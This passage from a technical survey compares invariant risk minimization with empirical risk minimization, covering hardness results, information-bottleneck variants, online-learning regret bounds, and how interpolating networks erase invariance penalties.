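The translation also preserves the number of solutions, so the problem remains hard even when there is at most one invariant subset and the environments are diverse enough to identify it. (The proof for this case uses a randomised translation.) It also remains hard when each input correlates with only a few others.

Accepting an approximate answer does not help much. Gu and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a squared error below $n^{-a}$ times the total variation of the label, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $a>0$ is any fixed constant. More data cannot lower this limit, because the result already assumes exact covariances. Choosing a small subset of inputs for ordinary regression is also NP-hard in general, but fast methods for it still achieve a reasonable error that shrinks as the data grows.

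These are worst-case results, and the constructed covariances may look nothing like real data. They are also about choosing a subset of inputs, so they don't directly show that minimising the IRMv1 objective is hard. But they imply that any fast method with a guarantee has to assume more than invariance and diverse environments.

One such assumption is that the inputs with an invariant effect are uncorrelated with one another in every environment. Each input can then be tested separately, which takes $n$ small regressions per environment instead of a search through $2^n$ subsets. In the example with $s=0.25$ and $0.75$, the best coefficient for $X_1$ alone is 1 in both environments, while that for $X_2$ alone changes from 0.24 to 0.48.

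Gu and colleagues turned this idea into a penalty on the absolute size of each coefficient, weighted more heavily for inputs whose individual coefficients vary more between environments. The method is the same as ERM when the penalty is zero. With a large enough penalty and unlimited data, it recovers the target exactly if the assumption about correlations holds. A second setting allows weaker assumptions but requires more computation.

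An intermediate penalty can be useful when the test environment is unlikely to be the worst case. Suppose that 95% of cows stand on grass and 95% of camels stand on sand in one training environment, and that both figures are 70% in the other. An invariant predictor ignores the background, which is the best choice if the association reverses completely. But it loses some accuracy wherever the association still holds for more than half of the animals, and an intermediate penalty keeps part of that accuracy.

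## Other conditions under which the two methods learn the same predictor

Covariate shift is one of several situations in which IRM and ERM learn the same predictor. In all of them, ERM's predictor satisfies IRM's invariance constraint. IRM minimises the same training risk as ERM, but only over predictors that satisfy this constraint. If ERM's predictor is among them, none of the others can have a lower risk, so IRM selects it too. This assumes that both methods give the environments the same weight. If several predictors tie for the lowest risk, IRM keeps those that satisfy the constraint. In IRMv1, an ERM predictor that satisfies the constraint has a zero gradient in every environment, so it minimises both the loss and the penalty, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ makes no difference.

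Passing the test means only that the methods agree. The predictor they share may work well in a new environment or fail completely.

### Covariate shift and models that are too simple

Under covariate shift, the average label given the input, $m$, is optimal in every environment, so ERM passes the test if it finds $m$. Ahuja and colleagues' sample-size bounds for this case therefore assume that the model class contains $m$. Without that assumption, the two methods can learn different predictors, even though the relationship between input and label never changes.

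For example, let $Y=X^2$ with $X$ between 0 and 1, and let the model be a line through the origin, $bX$. In environment A, all values of $X$ are equally likely. In environment B, larger values are more common, with density $2x$. The best slope is $\mathbb{E}[X^3]/\mathbb{E}[X^2]$, which is 0.75 in A and 0.80 in B. With equal amounts of data from A and B, ERM gives a slope of 0.78 and a mean squared error of about 0.013 in each environment. Only a slope of zero satisfies IRM's constraint in both environments, so IRM predicts 0 everywhere, with a mean squared error of 0.20 in A and 0.33 in B.

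This example has no spurious feature, but the constraint is sensitive to the model's approximation error, which depends on where the inputs lie. If the model could also use $X^2$, both methods would find the exact answer. IRMv1 is less strict than the exact constraint, because its objective is lower for the zero predictor than for ERM's line only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 1,000.

### Environments that do not differ

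If all training environments have the same distribution, ERM passes the test whether or not it relies on a spurious feature. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, if the colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both training environments, both methods are wrong 90% of the time when the colour's correlation with the label reverses. Lopez-Paz notes that more data from the same distribution may only reinforce such a bias. If the colour agreed with the label only 60% of the time in training, both methods would follow the digit and classify 75% of examples correctly in any environment. IRM's invariance constraint would not be responsible for that result, because the digit already predicts the label better than the colour does in training.

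Almost identical environments cause nearly the same problem. In the two-bit example, the penalty on ERM's predictor grows with the square of the difference in the colour's reliability between environments. If the colour agrees with the label 85.5% and 84.5% of the time instead of 90% and 80%, the $\lambda$ above which the invariant predictor has a lower IRMv1 objective than ERM's predictor rises from about 87 to about 8,700.

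### Labels that depend only on the invariant features

Many datasets consist of images that people have labelled by looking at the object. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied why IRM often fails to help on such data. (This is a different team from the one behind the sample-size bounds, with the same first author.)

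Invariant features are **fully informative** if, once they are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label in any environment. A cow's shape is fully informative if the labeller looked only at the animal. Invariant features are **partially informative** if the rest of the input adds information in at least one environment. Those in the original Colored MNIST are partially informative because the colour carries information about the label noise. An animal's shape in a blurred photograph could also be partially informative if the labeller used the background to guess the animal.

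When features are fully informative, the average label given the whole input depends only on features whose relationship with the label never changes. This is a case of covariate shift, so ERM and IRM should learn the same predictor. Whether they succeed depends on which inputs appear in training.

Ahuja and colleagues illustrate this with two binary features. The invariant feature $x_1$ equals the label exactly, and the spurious feature $x_2$ equals $x_1$ with a probability above one half that varies by environment. A linear classifier predicts 1 when

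$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2\ \ge\ \tfrac12(w_1+w_2).$$

Every classifier with $w_1>|w_2|$ makes no errors in any training environment. The classifier with $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0.9$ relies heavily on the spurious feature, but because it makes no errors, it is optimal in every environment and satisfies the IRM constraint. Adding environments, even infinitely many, doesn't help, because this classifier makes no errors in those either.

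This classifier is harmless as long as $x_2$ is 0 or 1, no matter how the correlation changes. But a test environment might contain $x_2=3$, like a pasture greener than any in training. With $x_1=0$, the left side of the inequality is then 2.7 and the right side is 0.95, so the classifier wrongly predicts 1.

#### Support overlap

The support of a feature is the set of values it can take. Here, supports overlap if every value that can occur in a test environment also occurs in some training environment. The frequencies of these values may differ by any amount between environments.

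The theorems concern linear classification with error rate as the loss. A hyperplane in the space of invariant features determines the label, which random noise then flips with a fixed probability $q<\tfrac12$. The observed input is an invertible linear mixture of the invariant and spurious features.

For classification, the invariant features must overlap between the training and test environments. Theorem 2 assumes that the invariant features are bounded in training and that a gap separates the two classes. Under these assumptions, if test environments can contain new invariant values, every deterministic algorithm fails in some environment. A slightly tilted hyperplane would fit the training data as well as the one that generated the labels, so no algorithm can distinguish the two, and all of a test environment's examples can lie in the region where they disagree. Linear regression doesn't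 have this problem because its targets are numerical values, not just labels for which side of the hyperplane each example is on, so the exact coefficients can be recovered from a small region.

Theorem 3 still assumes the gap, and also assumes that the invariant features overlap and that the spurious features are bounded in training. ERM and IRM both succeed if every combination of invariant and spurious features in testing also occurs in training, and both fail if the spurious features can take new values in testing.

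The proof of the failure generalises the two-feature example. If every training example is at least a distance $c$ from the true hyperplane, we can add a weight on the spurious features small enough that their contribution to the score never exceeds $c/2$ in training. This changes no training prediction, so the new classifier still has the lowest possible error rate, $q$, in every training environment. It therefore solves both ERM and IRM. But a large enough spurious value in a test environment will outweigh the invariant features and reverse the prediction.

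"Fail" here means that the solutions include bad classifiers as well as good ones, and neither objective distinguishes between them. Using the number of errors as the loss also makes the constraint weak. Under cross-entropy, making an error-free classifier more confident always lowers its loss, so when the labels are noise-free, no finite classifier satisfies the constraint exactly. But the gradient shrinks towards zero as confidence grows, so the IRMv1 penalty almost disappears.

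#### What an entropy penalty adds

Ahuja and colleagues choose among the tied classifiers using the information bottleneck principle, which favours representations that keep as little of the input as possible while still predicting the label. They measure how much a representation keeps by its entropy. In the two-feature example with 90% agreement, the two features together have an entropy of 1.47 bits, and the invariant feature alone has 1 bit. The spurious feature alone also has 1 bit, but predicting from it produces errors, so the invariant feature is the lowest-entropy representation that predicts perfectly.

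Adding this criterion to ERM gives IB-ERM, and adding it to IRM gives IB-IRM, which solves

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \sum_e h^e(w\cdot\Phi)\quad\text{subject to average risk}\le r\ \text{and the IRM constraint},$$

where $h^e$ is the entropy of the output in environment $e$ and $r$ is the highest training risk allowed.

Theorem 4 shows that both methods succeed in the fully informative case even if the spurious features do not overlap at all. It assumes that in training the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus independent, bounded noise with mean zero. If a classifier uses the spurious features, its score includes this noise, which raises the entropy. If its predictions are right for every value of the noise, they are also right when the noise is replaced by its average, zero. Removing the noise therefore lowers the entropy without changing any training prediction, and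 the resulting classifier depends only on the invariant features.

Entropy alone is not enough when the invariant features are only partially informative. Suppose that the label depends on two invariant bits together and is noisy, while a single spurious bit predicts it more accurately in training. The spurious bit has both lower entropy and lower risk, so IB-ERM chooses it. Only the invariance constraint rules it out. The guarantees are as follows, where the classification rows assume that the invariant features overlap:

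| Task | Invariant features | Spurious features overlap | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Fully informative | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classification | Fully informative | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Classification | Partially informative | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Classification | Partially informative | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Regression | Fully informative | Not required | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
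| Regression | Partially informative | Not required | No | Yes | No | Yes |

IB-IRM is the only method with a guarantee in every row, though each guarantee needs further conditions, such as enough diverse environments when the features are partially informative.

The practical version replaces entropy with the variance of the output and adds this variance to the IRMv1 objective with its own weight. Variance is a reasonable substitute because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so reducing the variance lowers the upper bound on entropy.

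The penalty can also speed up learning. In the two-feature example, gradient descent on the ordinary loss eventually finds the classifier that ignores the spurious feature, but very slowly. Theorem 5 compares the two methods by the ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant one. With 90% average agreement and a variance weight of 0.58, the ratio under ERM is still at least 0.09 when the penalty has brought it down to 0.001.

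#### The experiments

Ahuja and colleagues compared the four methods on simulated and image data. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Test set | Invariant features | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cows and camels, 3 environments | Fully informative | 58 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| Simulated cows and camels, 6 environments | Fully informative | 63 | 54 | 98 | 57 |
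| Colored MNIST, covariate shift | Fully informative | 60.3 | 61.5 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| Colored MNIST, original | Partially informative | 16.8 | 67.0 | 50.2 | 67.7 |
| Objects on coloured backgrounds | Fully informative | 22.7 | 18.5 | 31.7 | 25.1 |
| Camera-trap animals | Fully informative (assumed) | 49.8 | 54.6 | 56.4 | 54.1 |

ERM and IRM are close on most of the fully informative sets, as the theory predicts, and far apart on the original Colored MNIST. IRM's lead on the camera-trap images is about as large as ERM's standard deviation of 4.4 points across three runs.

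But the theorem about new spurious values doesn't explain most of the low scores. The covariate-shift version of Colored MNIST has ten digits and ten colours, and 10% of the images in one training environment are coloured at random. Every digit therefore appears in every colour, so both methods should succeed with unlimited data. A model trained on randomly coloured digits reached 99.0%. The shortfall must come from limited data or incomplete training, which fits the result about slow learning better. The simulated cows and camels are similar, since between 1% and 5% of the training animals have the wrong background. Only the test with objects on coloured backgrounds used colours absent from training. On that test, the entropy penalty raised ERM's accuracy by nine points, but only to 31.7%.

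Ahuja and colleagues describe IB-ERM as close to the ideal model on all the fully informative sets, but on one of them it scored only 71.8%, against 99.0% for the ideal model. IB-IRM, which they recommend when nobody knows which case applies, fell from 100% to 57% on the simulated animals when the number of environments rose from three to six. The good results on the original Colored MNIST depended on tuning the penalties with labelled data from the test environment. When validation data came from the training environments instead, all four methods scored between 16% and 20%.

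### Test environments that mix the training ones

ERM can also be as good as any alternative without learning IRM's predictor. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, proved a result of this kind for a repeated game. In round $t$ the learner chooses parameters $\beta_t$. An adversary then mixes a fixed set of environments in any proportions it likes, and the learner pays its risk $f_t(\beta_t)$ on the mixture. The learner's regret after $T$ rounds is

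$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\beta_t)-\min_\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\beta),$$

the extra loss compared with the best single predictor in hindsight.

ERM's strategy is to choose the parameters with the lowest total loss on all the environments so far. For losses that are strongly convex in the parameters (curved upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere), its regret grows at most like $\log T$. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that the adversary can force any learner's regret above

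$$\frac{g^2\sigma_{\min}}{16\,\sigma_{\max}^2}\log T,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest curvatures of the risks, and $g$ is the size of gradient that the adversary can always force. When $g>0$, no method, IRM included, can guarantee a slower rate than ERM's.

The simplest case is predicting a single number $b$ with square loss, when the target is $+1$ in one environment and $-1$ in the other. The mixture in round $t$ has an average target $c_t$ between $-1$ and $1$, and ERM predicts the average of the $c$ values from earlier rounds. From the second round on, the regret added in round $t$ equals the squared gap between $c_t$ and ERM's prediction, divided by $t$. This is at most $4/t$, or 0.04 by round 100, so the total regret grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds.

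The constant $g$ is zero when one predictor is optimal in every environment. In that case, ERM meets the condition for learning the same predictor as IRM, and the lower bound is vacuous. When the bound applies, ERM and IRM may learn different predictors, and the theorem only limits how much better IRM's guarantee could be.

That limit holds for mixtures of the training environments and for regret. If the colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, it agrees between 80% and 90% of the time in every mixture. The adversary therefore can't reverse the correlation, and IRM was designed to handle such reversals. Even against mixtures, ERM isn't the best choice for a single round judged by its worst-case loss. The worst mixture is always one of the original environments, so the learner should minimise its highest risk among those.

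If the adversary's sequence is so varied that the invariant predictor is the best in hindsight, ERM's average loss converges to that predictor's loss over many rounds.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also let the adversary go beyond mixtures by giving some environments slightly negative weights. The combined loss may then be non-convex. If the adversary responds to the learner's choices, no learner can guarantee that its average regret shrinks to zero. If the adversary has to fix its sequence in advance, making average regret shrink to zero is NP-hard, but with unlimited computation a version of ERM with added noise reaches a regret of order $\sqrt T$, the best possible rate. Since ERM fails on new domains in practice, they take these results as evidence that reweighting the training environments may be a poor model of such domains.

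### Large differences between training environments

Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that ERM approaches the invariant predictor when the training environments differ strongly. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that ERM does so when the spurious feature predicts poorly in the pooled data.

They start from a version of Arjovsky and colleagues' regression example, with a target $y=\gamma z_1+\varepsilon_1$ and an anti-causal feature $z_2=y+\varepsilon_2$. The noise terms $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent, with variances $b$ and $c$. With unlimited data, ERM gives the two inputs the coefficients

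$$\left(\gamma\,\frac{c}{b+c},\ \frac{b}{b+c}\right).$$

As $c$ grows, the coefficients approach the invariant solution, $(\gamma,0)$. But this formula describes a single environment, where there is no shift. It shows only that ERM ignores a very noisy spurious feature. The variance of $z_1$ doesn't appear in the formula, so environments could differ greatly in that variance without affecting the predictor.

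For several environments, Zheng and Teng average $c/(b+c)$ over them. ERM on pooled data averages the variances before taking the ratio, although the conclusion is similar. Their first dataset has three environments with $b=1$ and $c=1,2,3$, so the average $c$ is 2 and the spurious coefficient is $1/3$. The second has thirty environments with $c=1,2,\dots,30$, so the average is 15.5 and the coefficient falls to 0.06. They attribute the improvement to the greater shift, but one environment with $c=15.5$ would give exactly the same predictor. Even a coefficient of 0.06 offers no worst-case protection if $z_2$ can take extreme values.

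They also state that ERM finds an invariant predictor whenever the causal relationship is linear, unconfounded and the same in every environment. But ERM is biased in their own regression, which meets all three conditions, so the claim holds only if anti-causal features are also excluded. The problem is then covariate shift with a correct linear model.

A separate theorem claims that stronger shift improves prediction generally. Let $\alpha$ be an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference, between any two of $E$ training environments. For noise-free labels and $\alpha\le\log\frac{E-1}{2}$, the theorem states that any estimate differs noticeably from the correct labelling function in at most a share

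$$1-\frac{\alpha+\log2}{\log(E-1)}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2E}}$$

of the environments, with probability at least $1-\delta$. This cannot be right as stated. With 1,000 environments, the largest allowed $\alpha$ and $\delta=0.05$, the share is about 4%. But "any estimate" includes a predictor that gets every label wrong, which differs from the correct function in all 1,000. The first part of the formula has the form of Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits errors from below, not above.

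The Colored MNIST experiments compare the original training environments, where the colour disagrees with the label 10% and 20% of the time, with a pair where it disagrees 10% and 50% of the time. The label noise (25%) and the test environment (90% disagreement) are the usual ones:

| Training disagreement | ERM | IRM | Greyscale model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 28.3% | 15.2% | 64.5% |
| 10% and 50% | 49.5% | 57.4% | 64.5% |

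The change widens the gap between the environments, but it also lowers the colour's average agreement with the label from 85% to 70%. The digit agrees with the label 75% of the time, so it becomes the better predictor. In the two-bit problem, ERM would then use the digit and be 75% accurate in every environment, even if there were no gap.

The measured 49.5% is well below that, probably because the networks extracted less information from the digits than an ideal predictor would. The greyscale model, which was given no colour information, reached about 65%, so for these networks colour, at 70%, may still have been more predictive overall than the digits.

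Zheng and Teng also kept the colour noise at 10% in the first environment and raised it in steps to 55% in the second. ERM's accuracy in the reversed environment rose from 28% to 56%. Each five-point step widened the gap between the two environments by five points and lowered the colour's average agreement with the label by 2.5 points, so this experiment cannot separate the two explanations either. Their significance tests show only that the accuracy depends on the colour noise.

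The wider gap seems to help IRM. In the two-bit problem, the penalty weight at which the invariant predictor scores better than ERM's under IRMv1 falls from about 87 to about 9.5. In the experiment, IRM went from 13 points behind ERM to 8 points ahead. The methods still did not learn the same predictor. With 10% and 50% disagreement, ERM's two-bit predictor assigns the same classes as the invariant one, but colour still affects its confidence, so the two do not count as the same predictor.

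A cleaner comparison would vary the gap between environments and the average disagreement separately. In the two-bit problem, ERM learns the same predictor from 30% disagreement in both environments, where there is no gap, as it does from 10% and 50%. Disagreement of 30% and 70% keeps the 40-point gap, but the colour then matches the label exactly half the time in the pooled data, so ERM gives it no weight and learns the same predictor as IRM.

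## Overfitting and the loss of the invariance penalty

A finite sample can distort IRM's comparison of environments in two opposite ways. If the model has only a few possible inputs, sampling noise makes even the invariant feature look slightly different in each environment, and the exact constraint may then rule out every predictor except the one that always outputs 0. The constraint has no effect if the model is large enough to fit every training label.

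### When only the zero predictor is left

Kamath and colleagues demonstrated the first problem with three environments of the two-bit kind. The digit disagrees with the label 25% of the time in all three, and the colour disagrees 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. With these exact probabilities, full and scalar IRM both find the invariant predictor, which outputs half the digit bit. To imitate sampling error, they then changed each probability by at most 0.005:

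| Environment | Digit wrong | Colour wrong | Best coefficient for the digit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5% | 10.5% | 0.510 |
| 2 | 25.5% | 19.5% | 0.490 |
| 3 | 25.1% | 30.2% | 0.498 |

The digit's best coefficient now differs between environments, so no predictor that uses only the digit is optimal in all three. Using colour as well does not help. For a predictor $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$, the scalar test gives one quadratic equation per environment, and the only solution to all three is $w_1=w_2=0$. No other assignment of outputs to the four inputs passes the test either. Scalar IRM therefore returns the zero predictor, which has a loss of 0.5, although predicting half the digit bit would give a loss of about 0.375.

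Sampling errors of this size are common. With 7,500 examples from an environment, the observed error rate when predicting the label from the digit typically differs from 25% by half a percentage point.

With only the first two of these environments, there are two equations in two unknowns, and some non-zero solutions remain. One of them is 0.40 times the digit minus 0.08 times the colour. A shift of half a percentage point has cut the digit's weight by a fifth and made the colour's weight non-zero. The linear theory requires many environments, but in a finite sample each additional one makes the exact constraint harder to satisfy.

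IRMv1 is less strict because it only penalises violations. In the shifted environments, the predictor equal to half the digit bit has a total penalty of 0.000051. Its IRMv1 objective is lower than the zero predictor's when $\lambda$ is below about 7,300, and lower than that of ERM's predictor when $\lambda$ is above about 41. Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 gave similar results on the exact and shifted environments for small $\lambda$, but as $\lambda$ increased, the solution for the shifted environments abruptly switched to the zero predictor.

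The upper limit on $\lambda$ grows with the sample size. For the predictor that outputs half the digit bit, the gradient from a single example is $-0.25$ if the digit is right and $0.75$ if it is wrong, so it has mean zero and variance 0.1875. With $n$ examples per environment, the squared average gradient is therefore about $0.1875/n$ instead of zero. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of this over three environments. When $\lambda$ is larger than about $2n/3$, the penalty exceeds the 0.375 by which the predictor reduces the training loss.

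$\lambda$ has to grow with the sample size $n$, because with any fixed value the model still relies partly on colour, even with unlimited data. But it has to grow more slowly than $n$. In this problem, a $\lambda$ proportional to $\sqrt n$ would satisfy both requirements. Kamath and colleagues suggest increasing $\lambda$ "at an appropriate rate" but do not specify one. Even then, the method converges only to the scalar version of IRM, which can be worse than ERM when the labels have little noise.

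Kamath and colleagues also suggest relaxing full IRM by accepting a classifier whose loss in each environment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, but they leave open how to implement this. The slack in Ahuja and colleagues' sample-size bounds relaxes the scalar version in the same way.

### When fitting the labels satisfies the penalty

The full constraint restricts a predictor only at representation values that occur in more than one environment. Photographs rarely repeat, so a flexible network can give each training image a different value, leaving no shared values at which to compare environments.

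IRMv1 has the same weakness, which follows directly from its gradient. For square loss with the factor $\tfrac12$, the gradient in an environment with $n_e$ examples is

$$\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)=\frac1{n_e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\big(\Phi(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\Phi(x_i).$$

If the network interpolates, then $\Phi(x_i)=y_i$ for every training example and every term is zero, so the penalty and the loss are both zero in every environment. Neither can be negative, so the network minimises the IRMv1 objective for every $\lambda$, whatever features it uses.

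For logistic loss, the gradient approaches zero without reaching it. Let $m=y\,\Phi(x)$ be the margin of an example, which is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with confidence. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-wm})$, and its derivative at $w=1$ is

$$-\frac{m}{1+e^{m}}.$$

For the logistic loss, the derivative that the IRMv1 penalty squares has a size of 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.033 at 5 and 0.00045 at 10. If every example has a margin of 10, the penalty in each environment is about $2\times10^{-7}$. A $\lambda$ of one million would raise the penalty's contribution to the objective to 0.2, but the network could reduce that to 0.00002 by multiplying its outputs by 1.5.

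Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) proved in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* that any model with zero training loss solves both the original IRM problem and IRMv1. They also proved that other variants fail in similar ways, including REx (risk extrapolation), which penalises differences in risk between environments.

On Colored MNIST, memorisation may even favour networks that rely on colour. A network that follows the colour has to memorise about 7,500 of the 50,000 training images, because the colour disagrees with 15% of the labels. A network that follows the digit has to memorise about 12,500. Both then fit the training data perfectly and have zero invariance penalty. When the correlation between colour and label reverses, however, the colour-based network classifies only 10% of new images correctly, compared with up to 75% for the digit-based one.

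Lin and colleagues trained three-layer networks on Colored MNIST by ERM and tracked the REx penalty without applying it. They also measured the share of test predictions that changed when the colour changed. At first the network learned the colour, and both measures rose. Then it began to learn the digits, and the share of colour-dependent predictions fell somewhat before levelling off at 60–70%. The penalty, however, went to zero as the network memorised the data. It vanished sooner in wider networks and with fewer training images. The experiment shows that a network can have a low penalty and still rely heavily on colour. It does not show that IRM training would produce such a network, because these networks were never trained against the penalty.

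In *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained models on Colored MNIST with ERM and IRMv1, widening the hidden layers from 64 to 640 units. ERM's training and test accuracy both rose with width, as did those of a model trained on data without the spurious feature. IRMv1's training accuracy also rose, but its test accuracy fell once the width exceeded 160 units.

They also analysed a linear model that has many purely random features besides the invariant and spurious ones. If the features outnumber the training examples, a model that uses all of them can fit every label, so its objective is at least as low as that of a model restricted to the invariant features. If the spurious and random features alone outnumber the examples, the objective can reach zero without any invariant feature. With 500 examples in each of two environments, 1,001 such features are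 enough. This result holds for any set of environments, so meeting the diversity conditions in the infinite-data theorems does not prevent it.

### Why interpolation can rule out invariance

When good and bad interpolating models tie, training might still happen to choose a good one, but Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved in *Malign Overfitting* that in some simple problems no learning rule can do so reliably. The title plays on "benign overfitting", the observation that large networks that fit their training set perfectly often still predict well on similar data.

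Their data model has labels $y=\pm1$ with equal probability and inputs

$$x\sim\mathcal N\big(y\,\mu_c+y\,\theta\,\mu_s,\ \sigma^2I\big)$$

in $d$ dimensions. The invariant direction $\mu_c$ and the spurious direction $\mu_s$ are perpendicular, and only $\theta$, which lies between $-1$ and $1$, differs between environments. The learner receives $N_1$ examples with $\theta=\theta_1$ and $N_2$ with $\theta=\theta_2$, and has to produce a linear classifier $w$. Its error rate in an environment is

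$$Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu_c+\theta\,w\cdot\mu_s}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds $t$. The robust error is the highest error rate over all $\theta$. If $w\cdot\mu_s$ is at least as large as a positive $w\cdot\mu_c$, some $\theta$ cancels the signal entirely and the robust error is at least one half, no better than guessing.

With unlimited data, IRM would solve this problem given two environments with different $\theta$. The noise has the same variance in both, so a representation can have the same best classifier in both only if it discards $\mu_s$. Any failure therefore comes from the finite sample.

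The theorem sets $\theta_1=1$ and requires more than 65 examples per environment. It considers classifiers that fit every training example with some minimum margin, relative to the size of the inputs, which can be as small as one likes. With $N=N_1+N_2$, Wald and colleagues showed that one can choose the dimension, the noise and the strengths of the two signals so that each of these statements holds with a probability of at least 99%:

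- A two-stage algorithm that does not have to interpolate achieves a robust error below any chosen level.
- A simple average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, fits every training example.
- Any classifier that a learning rule produces and that fits every example with the minimum margin has a robust error of at least one half.

The last statement assumes that the directions $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are random, since otherwise a rule could output $\mu_c$ without using the data. The classifier $w=\mu_c$ is invariant and typically fits all the training data, so a good interpolating classifier exists, but the sample does not contain enough information to find it.

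The proof first reduces the problem to classifiers of the form $w=\sum_i\beta_iy_ix_i$. It can do this because, in a very high-dimensional space, any part of $w$ outside the span of the training inputs is almost perpendicular to both signals and has a negligible effect on new predictions. Wald and colleagues then show that fitting every example forces the total weight on the first environment to be clearly positive. That environment's examples all contain the spurious signal at full strength, so $w$ contains it too. Examples from the second environment can cancel it only if $\theta_2$ is clearly negative or their total weight is negative, and the theorem's conditions prevent either from removing enough of it.

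The result has demanding conditions. The proof assumes that $d$ is at least of order $N^2$, or around 800,000 for 900 examples, and generally needs the spurious signal to be stronger than the invariant one. The spurious correlation also must not reverse noticeably within the training data. With 500 examples per environment and the largest margin the theorem allows, $\theta_2$ must be above about $-0.01$. Wald and colleagues note that the result covers every $\theta_2$, with signals of similar strength, if the second environment is small enough. With the theorem's constants, which are probably loose, the first environment must have more than 4,600 times as many examples as the second.

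The theorem applies to IRMv1 only if IRMv1 interpolates with a sufficient margin. Wald and colleagues therefore added a weak penalty on the size of the weights to the IRMv1 objective and studied the solution as the weight penalty goes to zero. On linearly separable data, the solution approaches the classifier with the largest possible margin, as ordinary logistic regression does. The invariance gradient shrinks fastest when the smallest margin is as large as possible, so the IRMv1 penalty favours the same classifier as the loss.

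### Separating the fit from the invariance test

The two-stage algorithm enforces invariance on a model too small to interpolate. It works as follows:

1. Split the data from each environment in half.
2. On the first half, compute a separate classifier for each environment, $w_1$ and $w_2$, by averaging the inputs multiplied by their labels.
3. On the second half, choose two numbers $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the combined classifier $v_1w_1+v_2w_2$. They should give the best score subject to an invariance constraint, namely that positive examples receive the same average output in both environments.

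Suppose that $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0.5$. Apart from noise, the classifiers are $w_1=\mu_c+\mu_s$ and $w_2=\mu_c+0.5\mu_s$. The constraint selects the weights $v_1=-0.5$ and $v_2=1$, so the spurious parts cancel and the combined classifier is $0.5\mu_c$. But the negative weight on $w_1$ tends to push the training examples used to fit $w_1$ towards the wrong side of the decision boundary, and an interpolating rule must classify all of them correctly.

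Wald and colleagues tested this in simulations with 800 examples at $\theta=1$ and 100 at $\theta=0$. In low dimensions, IRMv1 and four other methods, including REx and GroupDRO, had clearly lower robust error than ERM. Above roughly 100 dimensions, they began to interpolate and their advantage shrank, until IRMv1 was nearly identical to ERM. This loss of advantage therefore appears at far lower dimensions than the proof requires. The two-stage algorithm did not interpolate and learned robust classifiers as the dimension grew. In this set-up, the ideal combination of classifiers uses only the one trained on the 100 examples at $\theta=0$.

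They also ran a test on Waterbirds, with 4,795 training images. A fixed network extracted 512 features from each image, a random layer mapped these to between 50 and 2,500 features, and a linear classifier was trained on the result. They measured how much the share of waterbirds that the classifier missed differed between backgrounds. A penalty on this difference worked until the classifier began to interpolate, at about 1,000 features, and then had no effect. Adding the same penalty to the two-stage method reduced the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features, but this reduction is relative to the two-stage method without a penalty, not to ERM. The results support the argument about interpolation, although the penalty was MinDiff, a fairness penalty, not IRMv1.

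### Smaller models and earlier stopping

A simpler remedy is to stop training before the network has memorised the data. IRM's original success on Colored MNIST fits this explanation. Its training accuracy was 70.8%, so the network was far from fitting every label and the penalty could still affect training. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DivIL*, describe the schedule used in that experiment, which keeps $\lambda$ low for 190 passes through the data and then raises it sharply. However, stopping early without an effective penalty could leave a model that relies on colour even more, because the networks in Lin and colleagues' experiment learned the colour before the digit.

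Another option is to use a model that is too small to memorise the training data. *RELand* (2023) does this to estimate landmine risk from tabular data. It removes several layers from TabNet, a neural network for tables, before applying IRM. The part that selects features has $d^2+3d$ parameters for $d$ inputs, or 2,650 for 50 inputs. This limits overfitting on a medium-sized dataset, but such a model would not be much use for raw images.

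Zhou and colleagues argue that small networks are also harder to train, since they can get stuck in poor solutions. Their method, sparse IRM, keeps a large network but allows only $K$ of its components to be active. Each component has a mask that is 0 or 1. The method learns the probability that each mask is 1 while minimising the IRM objective, and keeps the sum of these probabilities at or below $K$. An earlier method trained the full network before pruning it. Zhou and colleagues object that the full network may by then rely entirely on spurious and random features, in which case pruning cannot recover the invariant ones.

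Sparsity alone doesn't distinguish invariant features from spurious ones. If the two-bit model with colour error rates of 10% and 20% could use only one bit, ERM would choose the colour. The invariance penalty is still needed to make the model use the digit instead, but a smaller weight $\lambda$ is enough. The digit has the lower IRMv1 objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 25, compared with 87 when the model can combine both bits.

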